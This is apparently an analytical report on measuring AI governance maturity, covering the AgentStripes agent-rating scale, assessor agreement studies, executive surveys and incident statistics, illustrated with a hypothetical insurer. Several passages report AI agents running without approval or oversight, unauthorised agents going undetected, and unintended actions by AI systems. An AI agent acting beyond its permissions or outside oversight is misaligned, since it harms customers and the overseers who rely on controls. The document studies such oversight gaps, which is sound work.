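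Simulations are more useful for working out consequences that nobody built into them directly. Prakash and colleagues checked whether a rising share of agents without an owner predicts more incidents a month later. It did at the medium-sized hospital, with a correlation of 0.60, but at the largest hospital the correlation was about −0.47. A hospital that relied on this warning sign could check it against its own records.

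The insurer could also replace the assumed detection rates with real measurements, for example by planting a false clause in fifty drafts and counting how many its handlers catch. Until organisations collect figures like that, Acharya's 96.4% shows only what would happen if maturity worked as the simulation assumes. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a later proposal for governing agents, cites Acharya's study as "simulation evidence" that higher maturity goes with less sprawl and fewer incidents. That wording is accurate, but if a later paper left out the word "simulation", readers could mistake the finding for one observed in real organisations.

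### Rating the practice and the evidence separately

Another kind of test checks whether a rating stays the same when assessors repeat it. The most detailed one so far concerns AI agents, not organisations. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives a particular release of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. It covers 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent stops after a set number of steps, whether it waits for a person's approval before actions with real consequences, and whether its developers have kept passwords out of the published code.

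Each capability receives a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate grade records how good the evidence for that rating is and carries a credit between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows a possible counterpart for the insurer's rule that staff must check every letter.

| Grade | Evidence about the agent | Credit | Counterpart at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None that allows a rating | 0 | The assessor saw nothing about checks |
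| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | The policy requires a check |
| E2 | Code or settings | 0.70 | The software won't send a letter until someone confirms the check |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, after an integrity check | 0.85 | The insurer's records of past checks, which the assessor has verified |
| E4 | A published test that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | A published set of test letters |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests | 1.00 | The assessor plants false clauses and counts the catches |
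| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both | 1.00 | An outside body, unconnected with insurer or assessor, does the same |

The formula for each capability is

credit earned = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit.

A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate safeguard in the code usually scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. A good description can thus oddly outscore a decent working safeguard, so Naik and colleagues report the ratings and evidence grades separately. They then average the scores, weighting the most dangerous weaknesses three times as heavily as the mildest, and convert the result to a 100-point scale, with one stripe for every 12.5 points.

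Minimum requirements, called "gates", also limit how many stripes an agent can get. It stays at 0 if it fails on any of four basics, such as a documented purpose, and at 1 if any applicable safety capability is less than adequate. Documentation alone cannot take it past 2, because someone must first show its safety behaviours in actual runs, and it needs independent tests for 7.

Naik and colleagues applied the scale to 30 popular public agents using only their code and documentation, which limited each agent to two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other twelve received no definite level because the judges had too little evidence to decide. Without this limit, the best agent would still have reached only three stripes.

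### The same agents, rated again

The judges were panels of three language models from Anthropic's Claude family. For each agent, they received a dossier of at most 90,000 characters of its code and documentation. When a new panel judged the same dossiers, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Naik and colleagues also compared 22 agents that two panels had judged with different versions of the software and, for most agents, different dossiers. The panels assigned the same level to only 11 of the 22, with a kappa of 0.09, no better than chance. Yet when both panels rated a capability, they gave the same rating 84% of the time. The disagreement over levels came from capabilities that only one panel could rate. For example, if the file that limits an agent's running time is missing from the dossier,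 the judges abstain, the safety requirement remains open and the level changes. In all 22 cases where judges could not settle a gate requirement, the material they needed was in the release but not in their dossier.

The results also depended heavily on the rules for turning ratings into levels. Random changes to the weights and credits altered at most one of the 30 final levels, but relaxing the safety gate by a single point would alter 13. The researchers set these thresholds by their own judgement. They also changed the rule for missing evidence after seeing the first results. Under the old rule, 26 agents had one stripe and 4 had two. Under the new rule, 9 had none, 20 had one and 1 had two, counting agents with no definite level at the bottom of their possible range.

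The agreement figures also probably make the ratings look more reliable than they are, because judges from one family of models may make the same mistakes, and no human rated the agents. Software confirmed that 99% of the judges' quotations existed in the files, but nobody checked whether they supported the ratings. Nobody compared stripes with failures either, and Naik and colleagues say any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures is unsupported until they have done a larger study.

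### Would two assessors agree about an organisation?

No published study appears to have tested whether two assessors working separately would give the same organisation the same AI governance level. Naik and colleagues ran 600 literature searches on AI agents in October 2026 and found no report of how well assessors agreed on the levels of any maturity, readiness or governance model they examined. They describe Acharya's model as validated only by simulation.

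The closest evidence about organisations comes from software engineering. El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, studied a 1996 assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer. SPICE was an international project to create a standard for assessing software processes. One assessor from inside the company and one from outside attended the same interviews, took their own notes and rated each process separately on a four-point scale. Their agreement fell below the researchers' minimum on 6 of the 15 processes, in three cases because one assessor was systematically biased. Both assessors were experienced and had the same evidence, so assessors who gather their own evidence might well agree less.

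Three more recent tests rated documents, security measures or products, not the maturity of whole organisations:

- In *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist* (2025), four researchers scored the AI policies of 14 Italian universities on 27 questions. One university had no policy and served as a baseline. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.63, and most disagreements were by one point on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores describe what the universities had published and say little about what their staff do.
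- *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) covers 30 ratings of AI security controls by two assessors, also on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 18 and were one point apart on 11 more. They disagreed mostly where the evidence was a narrative description and there was no specific document or setting to inspect.
- *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2* deals with a quality assessment for health apps. Over three rounds of testing, median agreement between the assessing organisations rose from 0.54 to 0.67 on a measure similar to kappa, and the share of questions with poor agreement fell from 32% to 6%.

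The health app result suggests that designers can make a questionnaire more reliable by testing and revising it. Kabir, IBM, the Open Data Institute and AWS do not appear to have reported such a test for their governance ladders.

One-point disagreements can change the overall level if the lowest rating decides it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* presents a model with seven domains and five levels in which any failing domain caps the level. Suppose that one assessor gives the insurer 3 in all five areas. A second assessor agrees exactly 60% of the time in each area, as the two security assessors did, and is otherwise one point higher or lower with equal probability. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that no area falls below 3 is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The second assessor would therefore put the insurer at level 2 about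 two times in three. With seven domains, the chance that none falls below 3 is 21%. An average of the five ratings would round to 3 about 93% of the time. Letting the lowest rating decide protects against hidden weaknesses but makes the result much less repeatable.

Some of what Naik and colleagues learned should carry over to organisations. An assessor can record the evidence for each rating separately, refuse to give a high level on documents alone, and mark an area as undecided when evidence is missing, which is fairer than scoring it as a failure. But the figure of 27 out of 30 does not show how often two human assessors would agree about a company. A released agent is a fixed set of files, whereas a company changes between visits, and its staff may answer the same question differently the next time. Human assessors can, however, ask for a missing file, which the language-model judges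 could not do.

A proper test for organisations would add fairly little work to an ordinary appraisal. El Emam and colleagues advise splitting the assessment team into two matched groups that see the same evidence, rate it separately and discuss their judgements only after both have finished. This measures whether assessors judge the same evidence alike. The AgentStripes results suggest adding a version in which each group chooses its own interviews and documents. At the insurer, one group might interview only the head of claims while the other also interviewed the IT department, and only the second would learn that nobody responsible for the letters can change the chatbot.

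## Surveys that score companies on a maturity scale

A survey can score a thousand companies in the time an assessment team needs for a handful, because the companies rate themselves. One executive at each company fills in a form, and a formula turns the answers into a maturity level.

The most detailed survey of this kind, *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), comes from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture. It scored 1,000 companies on responsible AI, which it defined for respondents as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention" to benefit employees, businesses, customers and society. An outside firm collected the answers in February and March 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

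The respondents were board members and senior executives, such as chief risk officers and heads of technology, and each answered for one company. Every company had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Reuel and colleagues left out companies that had nothing to do with AI and executives who had no insight into decisions about responsible AI. They also left out companies that neither saw any AI risk as relevant nor expected AI regulation within five years. The sample covers 19 industries but leans towards large companies that already take an interest in responsible AI.

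### Two scores from one questionnaire

The organisational score covers structures, policies and roles. It averages eight questions whose answers match the five maturity levels and earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. For example, a company that gives no training gets 0, one that trains staff project by project gets 25, and one that gives continuing training for each role gets 100.

The operational score covers safeguards in the AI systems themselves. An executive first ticks the relevant risks on a list of thirteen, such as discrimination, data leaks and output errors, and then rates a set of safeguards for those risks as not applied, under assessment, ad hoc, rolling out or fully operational. A fully operational safeguard scores 100 points and any other answer scores 0, so the average is the percentage of relevant safeguards that are fully operational.

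Every safeguard counts equally towards the score, so for a company that ticks both of the corresponding risks, a carbon impact statement counts as much as a way of handling wrong outputs. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) explain that some safeguards may matter more than others, but that their importance depends on context and no set of weights would be objective.

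### The insurer's scores

Suppose that the head of risk at the insurer fills in the form. The organisational answers might be these:

| Topic | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Governance model | In operation across the company, with clear roles, reporting and targets | 75 |
| Risk management | Rolling out a framework for AI risks | 75 |
| Finding risks | Rolling out a structured approach | 50 |
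| Reducing risks | Comprehensive techniques, with checkpoints and reviews | 75 |
| Monitoring | Rolling out a central plan | 50 |
| Cybersecurity | Existing policies, applied ad hoc to AI incidents | 50 |
| Leadership | The board takes full responsibility and oversees policies | 75 |
| Training | One-time training for each role | 75 |

The points add up to 525, and 525 ÷ 8 = 65.6. That puts the insurer at level 4, "Managed", which runs from 62.5 to 87.5.

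For the operational score, the head of risk ticks two risks, output errors and misuse or overreliance by users. Each risk has six safeguards, twelve in total. Four are fully in operation: a backup plan for outages, filters on the chatbot, training on its limits and a code of conduct. Five are rolling out and three are ad hoc. The score is the share fully in operation, 4 ÷ 12 = 33.3%, which is level 2, "Assessing".

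The head of risk reported clear roles despite the insurer's accountability gap, and nobody checked the answer.

The insurer's audit trail does not enter the calculation. Unlike the ladders from Kabir, IBM, the Open Data Institute and AWS, this model includes a safeguard for logging and tracing a system's outputs. But that safeguard belongs to the "accountability" risks, and Reuel and colleagues asked executives only about safeguards for the risks they had ticked. The questionnaire's example of an accountability risk is copyright infringement, so an insurer could easily leave the box empty. Only 26% of companies ticked it, so missing logs like those in home claims could not have affected the scores of the other 74%.

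### What the 1,000 companies reported

The two scores use the same bands, but the companies did far better on one than on the other.

| Level | Score | Organisational | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | 0–12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3 Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4 Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5 Optimized | 87.5–100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

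About 72% of companies were at level 4 or 5 for organisation, but only 7% were for operation. The average operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies had no relevant safeguard fully in operation. The paper's text does not report the average organisational score, but the regression results imply about 70. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies have formal structures and policies but lag in carrying them out, and warn that some may look better prepared than they are.

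No company reached the top level on both scores, but only eight reached the top operational level. If the two scores were unrelated, there would be about a 47% chance that none of those eight was also among the 8.9% of companies at the top organisational level. The finding therefore adds very little to what the table shows.

Among the companies surveyed, 45.5% had an AI ethics board or equivalent, although the Open Data Institute's maturity scale includes such a body only at level 5. A quarter had created a senior executive role specifically for responsible AI.

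Of the executives surveyed, 88% agreed that the developers of foundation models, rather than the organisations that use them, will be responsible for mitigating all the associated risks. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. But 72% also agreed that employees and end users will play a pivotal role in finding and reducing risks, so at least 60% must have agreed with both statements. They may have taken the statement about developers as a forecast about legal liability, because it says who "will be" responsible. If they meant that developers would do the work of mitigating risks, the insurer's customer would be poorly protected, because the chatbot's developer has never seen the customer's contract and cannot tell that the exclusion does not exist.

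### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The insurer's answer of "rolling out" scored 75 points for risk management, 50 for finding risks, and none for a safeguard. Work in progress counts towards the organisational score but not the operational score.

If the safeguards earned points on the same steps as the organisational answers, the insurer would have 4 × 100 + 5 × 75 + 3 × 50 = 925 points. Dividing by 12 gives 77.1, or "Managed". The insurer's operational level would rise from 2 to 4 and its operational score would exceed its organisational one, although nothing in the company had changed.

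The strict rule is reasonable for the operational score taken alone. That score is meant to count working protection, and a check that covers motor claims but not yet home claims does nothing for a customer with a burst pipe. But Reuel and colleagues subtract one score from the other and call the difference a gap between planning and execution, when part of it comes from scoring operational safeguards more strictly. They could measure that part by rescoring all the safeguards with partial credit.

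The scoring may also explain a second result. In a regression, Reuel and colleagues found that each extra risk an executive ticked was associated with an operational score 0.65 points lower. They suggest that companies with more risks find them harder to manage. The effect is small, since an executive who ticked nine risks instead of four would score about three points lower on average. The organisational score was not significantly linked to the number of risks.

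When a company ticks a risk, the survey includes that risk's safeguards in the company's average. If the insurer's head of risk also ticked accountability, seven more safeguards would count, including logs and outside audits. The insurer has none of them fully in operation, since only the motor team keeps logs. Its score would fall from 33.3% (4 ÷ 12) to 21.1% (4 ÷ 19) because the head of risk had noticed a real problem.

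The results for particular risks fit this explanation fairly well. Companies that ticked accountability scored 4.0 points lower on operation, and those that ticked misuse and overreliance scored 3.5 points lower. Reuel and colleagues found safeguards least developed for misuse and overreliance, so ticking that risk would lower a company's average. But companies that ticked the risk of losing customers also scored 2.9 points lower, and the form has no safeguards specific to that risk, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the results.

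More candid answers would have a similar effect. An executive who admits to nine risks may also describe a safeguard as "rolling out" when a more complacent one would call it "fully operational". Asking every company about the same safeguards would remove the effect of the scoring rule but not the effect of candour.

### Did regulation go with lower scores?

Reuel and colleagues also report that companies more exposed to AI regulation had lower scores of both kinds, though I may have the direction of this finding reversed.

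Respondents said whether their company expected to be subject to AI regulation. The possible answers, in order, were already subject, within three years, within five years, no, and unsure. The answers were numbered for the analysis, and each one-point increase went with an organisational score 2.1 points lower and an operational score 2.3 points lower. The paper does not give the numbering. If the numbering followed that order, a higher number means later regulation or none, and companies already under regulation scored highest.

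The published figures favour that reading. The regression line for the organisational score starts at about 75 and falls by 2.1 points for each step up the answer scale, so an average score of about 70 requires an average answer of about 2.3. If the answers were numbered in the order they appear on the form, that lies between "within three years" and "within five years". If they were numbered in reverse, it lies between "no" and "within five years", which is hard to believe of large companies in early 2024, when the EU was adopting its AI Act.

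Reuel and colleagues also attribute the high scores of healthcare and life sciences companies partly to heavier regulation. This explanation fits the reversed finding better than the finding they report. Either way, the data cannot show whether regulation caused the scores, because companies in heavily regulated industries differ in many other ways.

### The authors' limitations, and a reply

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their survey excludes smaller companies, collects subjective answers, and relies on people who were easy to reach and chose to take part. Executives may also have given the answer that sounds best, and people in different countries may answer the same question differently. To reduce these problems, the researchers kept the survey anonymous, tested it beforehand, worded some questions indirectly or in reverse, and removed people who answered suspiciously fast.

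Most of these biases push scores upwards, because executives are more likely to overrate their company than to underrate it, and companies with nothing to report are less likely to volunteer. Dishonest answers are therefore unlikely to explain the low operational scores, and the true share of companies with nearly every relevant safeguard working may well be below 0.8%. But respondents who wanted to look good could account for much of the 72% at levels 4 and 5 in the organisational scores.

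One weakness can instead lower scores, especially for organisations that only use AI, because some questions had no "not applicable" option. For example, one safeguard for transparency risks is documenting the choices behind a model's design, which an insurer that buys its chatbot cannot do. It would have to answer "not applied" and lose points for its supplier's job. The survey mixed companies that build AI with companies that only buy it, so some of the low scores may reflect questions better suited to builders.

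Reuel and colleagues could have measured the effect of relying on one respondent per company by sending the form to a second executive at fifty of them. Even the two trained assessors at the British aircraft manufacturer disagreed about several processes.

Accenture, which supported the work financially and employs four of the seven authors, also had an interest in the result because it advises companies on responsible AI.

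### "Fewer than 1%"

*Responsible AI From Compliance To Confidence* (2024), Accenture's report for its clients, regroups the same 1,000 companies into four stages. Of these companies, 8% had established principles, 78% had built a programme, 14% had put responsible AI into practice and none were "pioneers". Most companies are therefore at the second stage of four on this scale, whereas most were "Managed" on the organisational scale in the paper. Accenture reports that executives expect a company that becomes a pioneer to increase its AI-related revenue by 18% on average, but this figure is a guess because no company had reached that stage.

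A larger survey of 1,500 companies followed in 2025, and *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide by the World Economic Forum and Accenture, gives the results. The share of companies at stage 3 rose from 14% to 19%, but the share at stage 1, where efforts are ad hoc, also rose, from 8% to 14%. The share at stage 2 fell from 78% to 67%, and fewer than 1% were at stage 4.

That last figure has been the most widely repeated. In February 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* opened with it as the share of organisations that have "fully operationalized responsible AI practices". Stage 4 requires much more than working safeguards, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of companies have none. A company at that stage anticipates risks, involves outsiders and deals with risks across its suppliers and customers. The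 19% at stage 3 have already put a variety of measures in place systematically, but don't anticipate risks well enough to reach stage 4. An insurer that compared every letter with the contract and kept every draft could still be at stage 3.

The regional results are a reason to be cautious about the trend. In 2024 Latin America had the lowest average organisational score and North America was among the leaders. In 2025 the share of companies at stage 3 or above was 32% in Latin America and 14% in North America. The two measures differ, and the Latin American group had only 104 companies. Still, the two regions are unlikely to have swapped positions in a year, and a change in who answered the survey is a more likely explanation. The rise at stage 1 may also come from companies that have only just adopted AI, which would start at the bottom.

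### McKinsey's AI trust maturity survey

The consulting firm McKinsey has twice run a survey with the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report on the state of AI. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) presents the newest results, from about 500 organisations surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment.

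Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines a scale with four levels. At level 1 an organisation has developed foundational practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them. At level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 a comprehensive and proactive set of practices is fully working. The average score was 2.3, slightly above level 2. Asia-Pacific averaged 2.5, Europe 2.3, and North and Latin America 2.2 each. The survey has no responses from China.

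McKinsey rates five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents. Strategy, governance and agent controls were the weakest, and only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher in them. McKinsey attributes this to technical and risk management abilities advancing faster than oversight.

This is nearly the opposite of the result from Stanford and Accenture, where structures and policies were well ahead of working safeguards. Deloitte's *Banking on trust*, which has data from the first half of 2026, has a similar result to McKinsey's. Organisational structure was the least mature dimension among banks, and 13% of banks were at the leading stage. Practice may have overtaken structure since early 2024, as companies bought software with controls built in. The difference could also come from the scoring, since changing the credit for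 safeguards was enough to reverse the order of the insurer's two scores. McKinsey describes its dimensions and levels but doesn't explain how it turns answers into a score, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation as they can with the 2024 survey.

It is unclear whether McKinsey's maturity scale starts at 0 or 1. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the company's article on the previous round, describes a scale of 0 to 4, but the lowest of the four levels is 1. An average of 2.3 is 58% of the way up a scale from 0 to 4 but 43% of the way up one from 1 to 4.

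Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on the maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without one. But the scale includes governance, so the gap may exist only because having an owner raises the score.

Other surveys let respondents choose a stage directly, which is quicker but leaves more to their judgement. In PwC's (2025) survey of US business leaders, 61% placed their organisations in the "strategic" or "embedded" stages. In a Deloitte survey of financial services firms, 23% said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Neither figure is comparable with McKinsey's 2.3, because respondents interpret "embedded" and "mature" for themselves.

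### What has changed since 2024

The average score in McKinsey's previous round, which the AI Index dates to 2024, was 2.0, so it rose by 0.3. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this. Even if companies' scores typically lay 0.8 points from the average, a wide spread on a four-point scale, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, with 750 and 500 respondents, would be about 0.05.

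A change in the mix of companies that answered is harder to rule out, because McKinsey doesn't report surveying the same organisations each time. For the earlier round, McKinsey gave the United States an average of 2.4, while the AI Index gives North America 2.1. That gap is as large as the whole rise, and unless Canadian companies scored far lower than American ones, the two sources must have grouped or weighted the answers differently. The added dimension, agent controls, is among the weakest areas, so if it counts towards the average, the four older dimensions probably improved by more than 0.3.

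Other answers suggest that governance has become more formal. The share of respondents whose organisations had no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. More companies are also working to reduce inaccuracy. In 2024, 60% considered it a relevant risk and 55% were working to reduce it. In the newest round, the figures were 74% and 71%. The gap between recognising a risk and working to reduce it is wider for unintended actions by AI systems, a new item on the list, which 44% considered relevant and 29% were working to reduce.

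However, organisations did not become more confident about handling incidents. The share that reported an AI incident stayed at 8%, but the share of those that rated their response as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. With 500 organisations in the survey, 8% is only about 40, so the fall could be anywhere from about 5 to 45 percentage points. The 8% may also be too low, because organisations can report only the incidents they notice.

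AI agents have also changed what the scores need to cover. The Stanford and Accenture questionnaire includes no questions about safeguards designed for agents, such as limits on their permissions or a requirement that a person approve their actions in advance. If the insurer let its chatbot send letters and approve payments on its own, its score on the 2024 form could stay the same.

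## Surveys of written policies, actual use and audit records

Maturity surveys combine many answers into one score. Other surveys cover individual practices, such as whether a company has a written AI policy or whether staff check the software's output. These results depend less on a scoring rule, but they still depend on who answers.

### What policies contain

In *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used text mining (software that finds word patterns across many documents) to analyse the generative AI guidelines and policy statements of 160 companies in fourteen sectors. They expect businesses to need different rules, even within one sector. For example, a traditional bank and a financial technology company may treat data security differently.

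The 160 companies are a good sample for studying what policies contain, but they cannot be used to measure how common policies are, because every company in the dataset has one. According to *IGGA* (2025), which describes the dataset, the researchers looked for leading companies with official guidelines and replaced any that had none with a similar company that did.

A search for published policies can leave out many organisations. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) covers ten leading European universities with public guidelines on generative AI. The researchers had to check 27 universities to find them, because 17 had published nothing. Some of the 17 may have had internal rules.

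The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of privacy among people who use ChatGPT at work, lists four restrictions that an employer might impose:

- Only certain departments or people may use the chatbot.
- Staff must take training before they get permission.
- Staff may use it only with documents up to a set level of confidentiality.
- Staff must anonymise whatever they type in.

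All four control who uses the chatbot or what goes into it, which makes sense in a study of privacy. None would have stopped the insurer's letter about the burst pipe, because the handler could have belonged to an approved department, taken the training and removed the customer's name, and the draft would still have cited an exclusion that isn't in the contract. A policy needs a separate rule about the chatbot's output.

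Saxton (2026), in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't*, treats writing a policy and checking AI output as separate jobs. Saxton, who publishes a set of AI controls for organisations, wants the written policy to name an owner, set a review date and state which uses are permitted, which need approval and which are prohibited. Saxton also wants the organisation to decide, for each use of AI, who checks the output, when they check it and what authority they have to stop it.

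### Why estimates of coverage run from 98% to 31%

The highest estimate comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY, which surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy. When EY (2026) announced the survey of senior AI executives in September 2026, it concluded that processes and controls were not keeping pace with the spread of AI.

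The figure was much lower among leaders of business transformation programmes around the world who were asked the same question. Bacudo (2026), in *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind*, reports that 46% of 185 leaders said their organisation had an AI governance policy. Another 27% said it had no policy and no plan to introduce one. The Business Transformation World Summit, an events business, collected the answers between May and August 2026.

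Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 52 points. With 185 respondents, the margin of error on 46% is about 7 points either way.

The two surveys had different respondents. A listed company worth a billion dollars has lawyers, auditors and investors who expect to see a policy, and EY's respondents make decisions about AI, so a missing policy would reflect badly on them. Bacudo mentions no minimum size for the companies in the other survey.

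The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 4,450 businesses including sole traders, found that large businesses were more likely than smaller ones to have a formal written AI policy. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 56% had one. That is far below the 98% in EY's survey, but EY mostly surveyed companies with many more than 250 employees.

Survey results also depend on wording. In *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), an article from the news distributor Stacker, 91% of executives said their organisations had governance policies. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme, a term that suggests more than a document. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* cites an ISACA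 survey of European IT and business professionals in which 31% of organisations had a "formal, comprehensive" policy. A one-page rule about chatbots might count as a policy for EY but not for ISACA.

| Who answered | What they reported having | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Senior decision-makers at large US public companies (Neely, on EY's survey) | Formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| Executives (Stacker) | AI governance policies | 91% |
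| Large UK businesses (UK government) | Formal written policy | 56% |
| Transformation leaders worldwide (Bacudo) | AI governance policy | 46% |
| Organisations in BSI's research (BSI) | AI governance programme | 38% |
| European IT and business professionals (AI, Data & Analytics Network, on ISACA's survey) | Formal, comprehensive policy | 31% |

Employees report fewer policies than executives do. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About two in five employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The survey ran in late 2024 and early 2025, so its earlier date probably explains part of the gap with EY's 98%. The rest may come from small employers and from policies that staff have never seen,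 such as one on the insurer's internal website that executives know about but claims handlers have never read.

The word "policy" also covers unwritten rules. In the UK government survey, only 17% of the businesses that used AI said they had no AI policy. Yet Saxton reports that most businesses in another government team's in-depth interviews in 2026 had no documented policy or governance. Both results can be true if many businesses count an instruction from the boss as a policy. At the insurer, that might be a team leader telling handlers not to paste in medical notes. The rule is sensible, but a new handler might never hear it because it isn't part of a formal AI policy.

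### What EY's 202 companies do with their policies

EY's survey is useful mainly because it asked the same companies about policy and practice. According to Neely, 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems. Since only 2% lacked a policy, at least 24% had a formal policy but could not detect a basic breach of it.

The remaining 74% may be too optimistic, because an executive can say that the company detects unauthorised agents without having tested whether it does. The insurer could easily test this by asking someone in IT to connect a harmless agent to the claims inbox and timing how long the security team takes to find it.

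Some 47% of decision-makers said their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance processes* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports the figure, as the share who know of such a case. Decision-makers don't hear about every shortcut, so the true share could be higher. But the figure counts a company that skipped one approval in three years the same as one that skips most of them.

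Of the 91% of companies that were piloting or deploying AI agents, about half had not updated their governance for the risks of agents. For example, a policy from 2024 might require handlers to check every letter but not cover an agent that sends letters by itself, and a company with that policy could still truthfully tell EY that it has a formal policy.

More than a third of the companies, 36%, had already had an AI incident with material negative effects.

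The most encouraging result comes from assurance reviews, which are formal checks of whether an AI system works as intended and follows the rules. Of the companies that held these reviews, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The figure counts companies rather than AI systems, so a company that reviewed twenty systems and found a fault in one could be included. Companies also probably review their riskiest systems first. Still, finding problems is some evidence that the reviews were more than a formality. EY sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

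EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a separate survey of technology companies published in March, reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, and that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, since few companies vet any software exhaustively. The first is more serious, and is probably an underestimate because leaders can count only the initiatives they know about.

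### Checking outputs in British businesses

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is the British government's second survey of AI adoption. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, and researchers then held 50 longer interviews with businesses from the survey. In Saxton's summary of the findings, the share of businesses with five or more employees that used AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. Among the users, 81% reported at least some human input or checking of outputs, against 84% in 2025.

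Saxton treats the lower figure as a decline in checking, but it may be chance. The 2025 figure is based on about 645 businesses that used AI, and the 2026 figure probably on about 1,100. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is nearly 2 points before accounting for how the researchers weighted the answers, so a fall of 3 points is too small to establish a trend.

The rise in unchecked use is better supported, because it follows from the growth in adoption. Businesses that used AI without reporting any checking made up about 2.6% of all businesses in 2025 (16% of 16%) and about 6.1% in 2026 (19% of 32%). Some of these businesses may not have known the answer.

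Fewer than 1% of large businesses reported doing no checks on AI outputs, compared with 8% of medium-sized businesses, which have 50 to 249 employees. Saxton guesses that several teams in a company of that size start using AI before anyone has the authority to oversee it.

"At least some" human input is a low standard. The insurer would belong to the 81% because its handler changed two sentences in the letter about the burst pipe. DSIT's 2025 survey, *AI Adoption Research*, also found that 67% reported significant input or checking and 2% reported none. A respondent could report significant input even if nobody had compared the clauses with the contract.

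### Use that the organisation doesn't see

Interviewers for the 2025 survey asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, so, as DSIT acknowledges, the survey gives no insight into shadow AI. That person can describe the chatbot the company bought, but not the free account an employee uses on their phone.

Surveys of employees give better evidence of actual use, though people may not admit to breaking rules even anonymously. In a survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, almost half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke company policy, including putting company information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own, and about two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

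That last figure may be compatible with the 81% of British businesses that report checking. A business counts as checking if somebody there checks some outputs, while an employee counts as careless after relying on one unchecked answer. The insurer could therefore report checking and also employ people who count as careless.

In the Stacker article, 79% of executives said that employees worked around their AI governance policies. If the same executives answered this question and the one about having policies, at least 70% reported having policies that staff work around. "Work around" might mean anything from pasting a paragraph into the wrong chatbot to building an unapproved agent, so the figure is weak evidence of how much harm results.

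A company that monitors its network will find more shadow AI than one that doesn't, and its executives will report more of it. A maturity assessment that marks companies down for every unapproved tool they discover therefore gives them a reason not to look. It would be fairer to assess how a company searches for these tools and what it does when it finds them, for example whether it approves a popular tool after checking its data terms.

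### How many organisations have had an incident?

The surveys disagree even more about failures than about policies.

In December 2026 EY and the research firm Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EY's Chinese-language release, 99% of organisations had to step in at least once in the past year because of a problem or near miss with an AI agent. The other figures in the table come from surveys already described.

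| What counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A problem or near miss with an agent that required intervention | Business and government leaders (EY and Oxford Economics) | 99% |
| An AI failure in the last year | Organisations in BSI's research (BSI) | 75% |
| A confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the last year | Technology executives (EY, March) | 45% |
| An AI incident with material negative effects | Leaders at large US public companies (Neely, on EY's survey) | 36% |
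| An AI incident | Organisations in McKinsey's newest round | 8% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. A handler catching and correcting a wrong clause counts as a near miss, and nearly every organisation that uses AI must have had one. Confirmed or suspected leaks are a much narrower category, although including suspected leaks broadens it.

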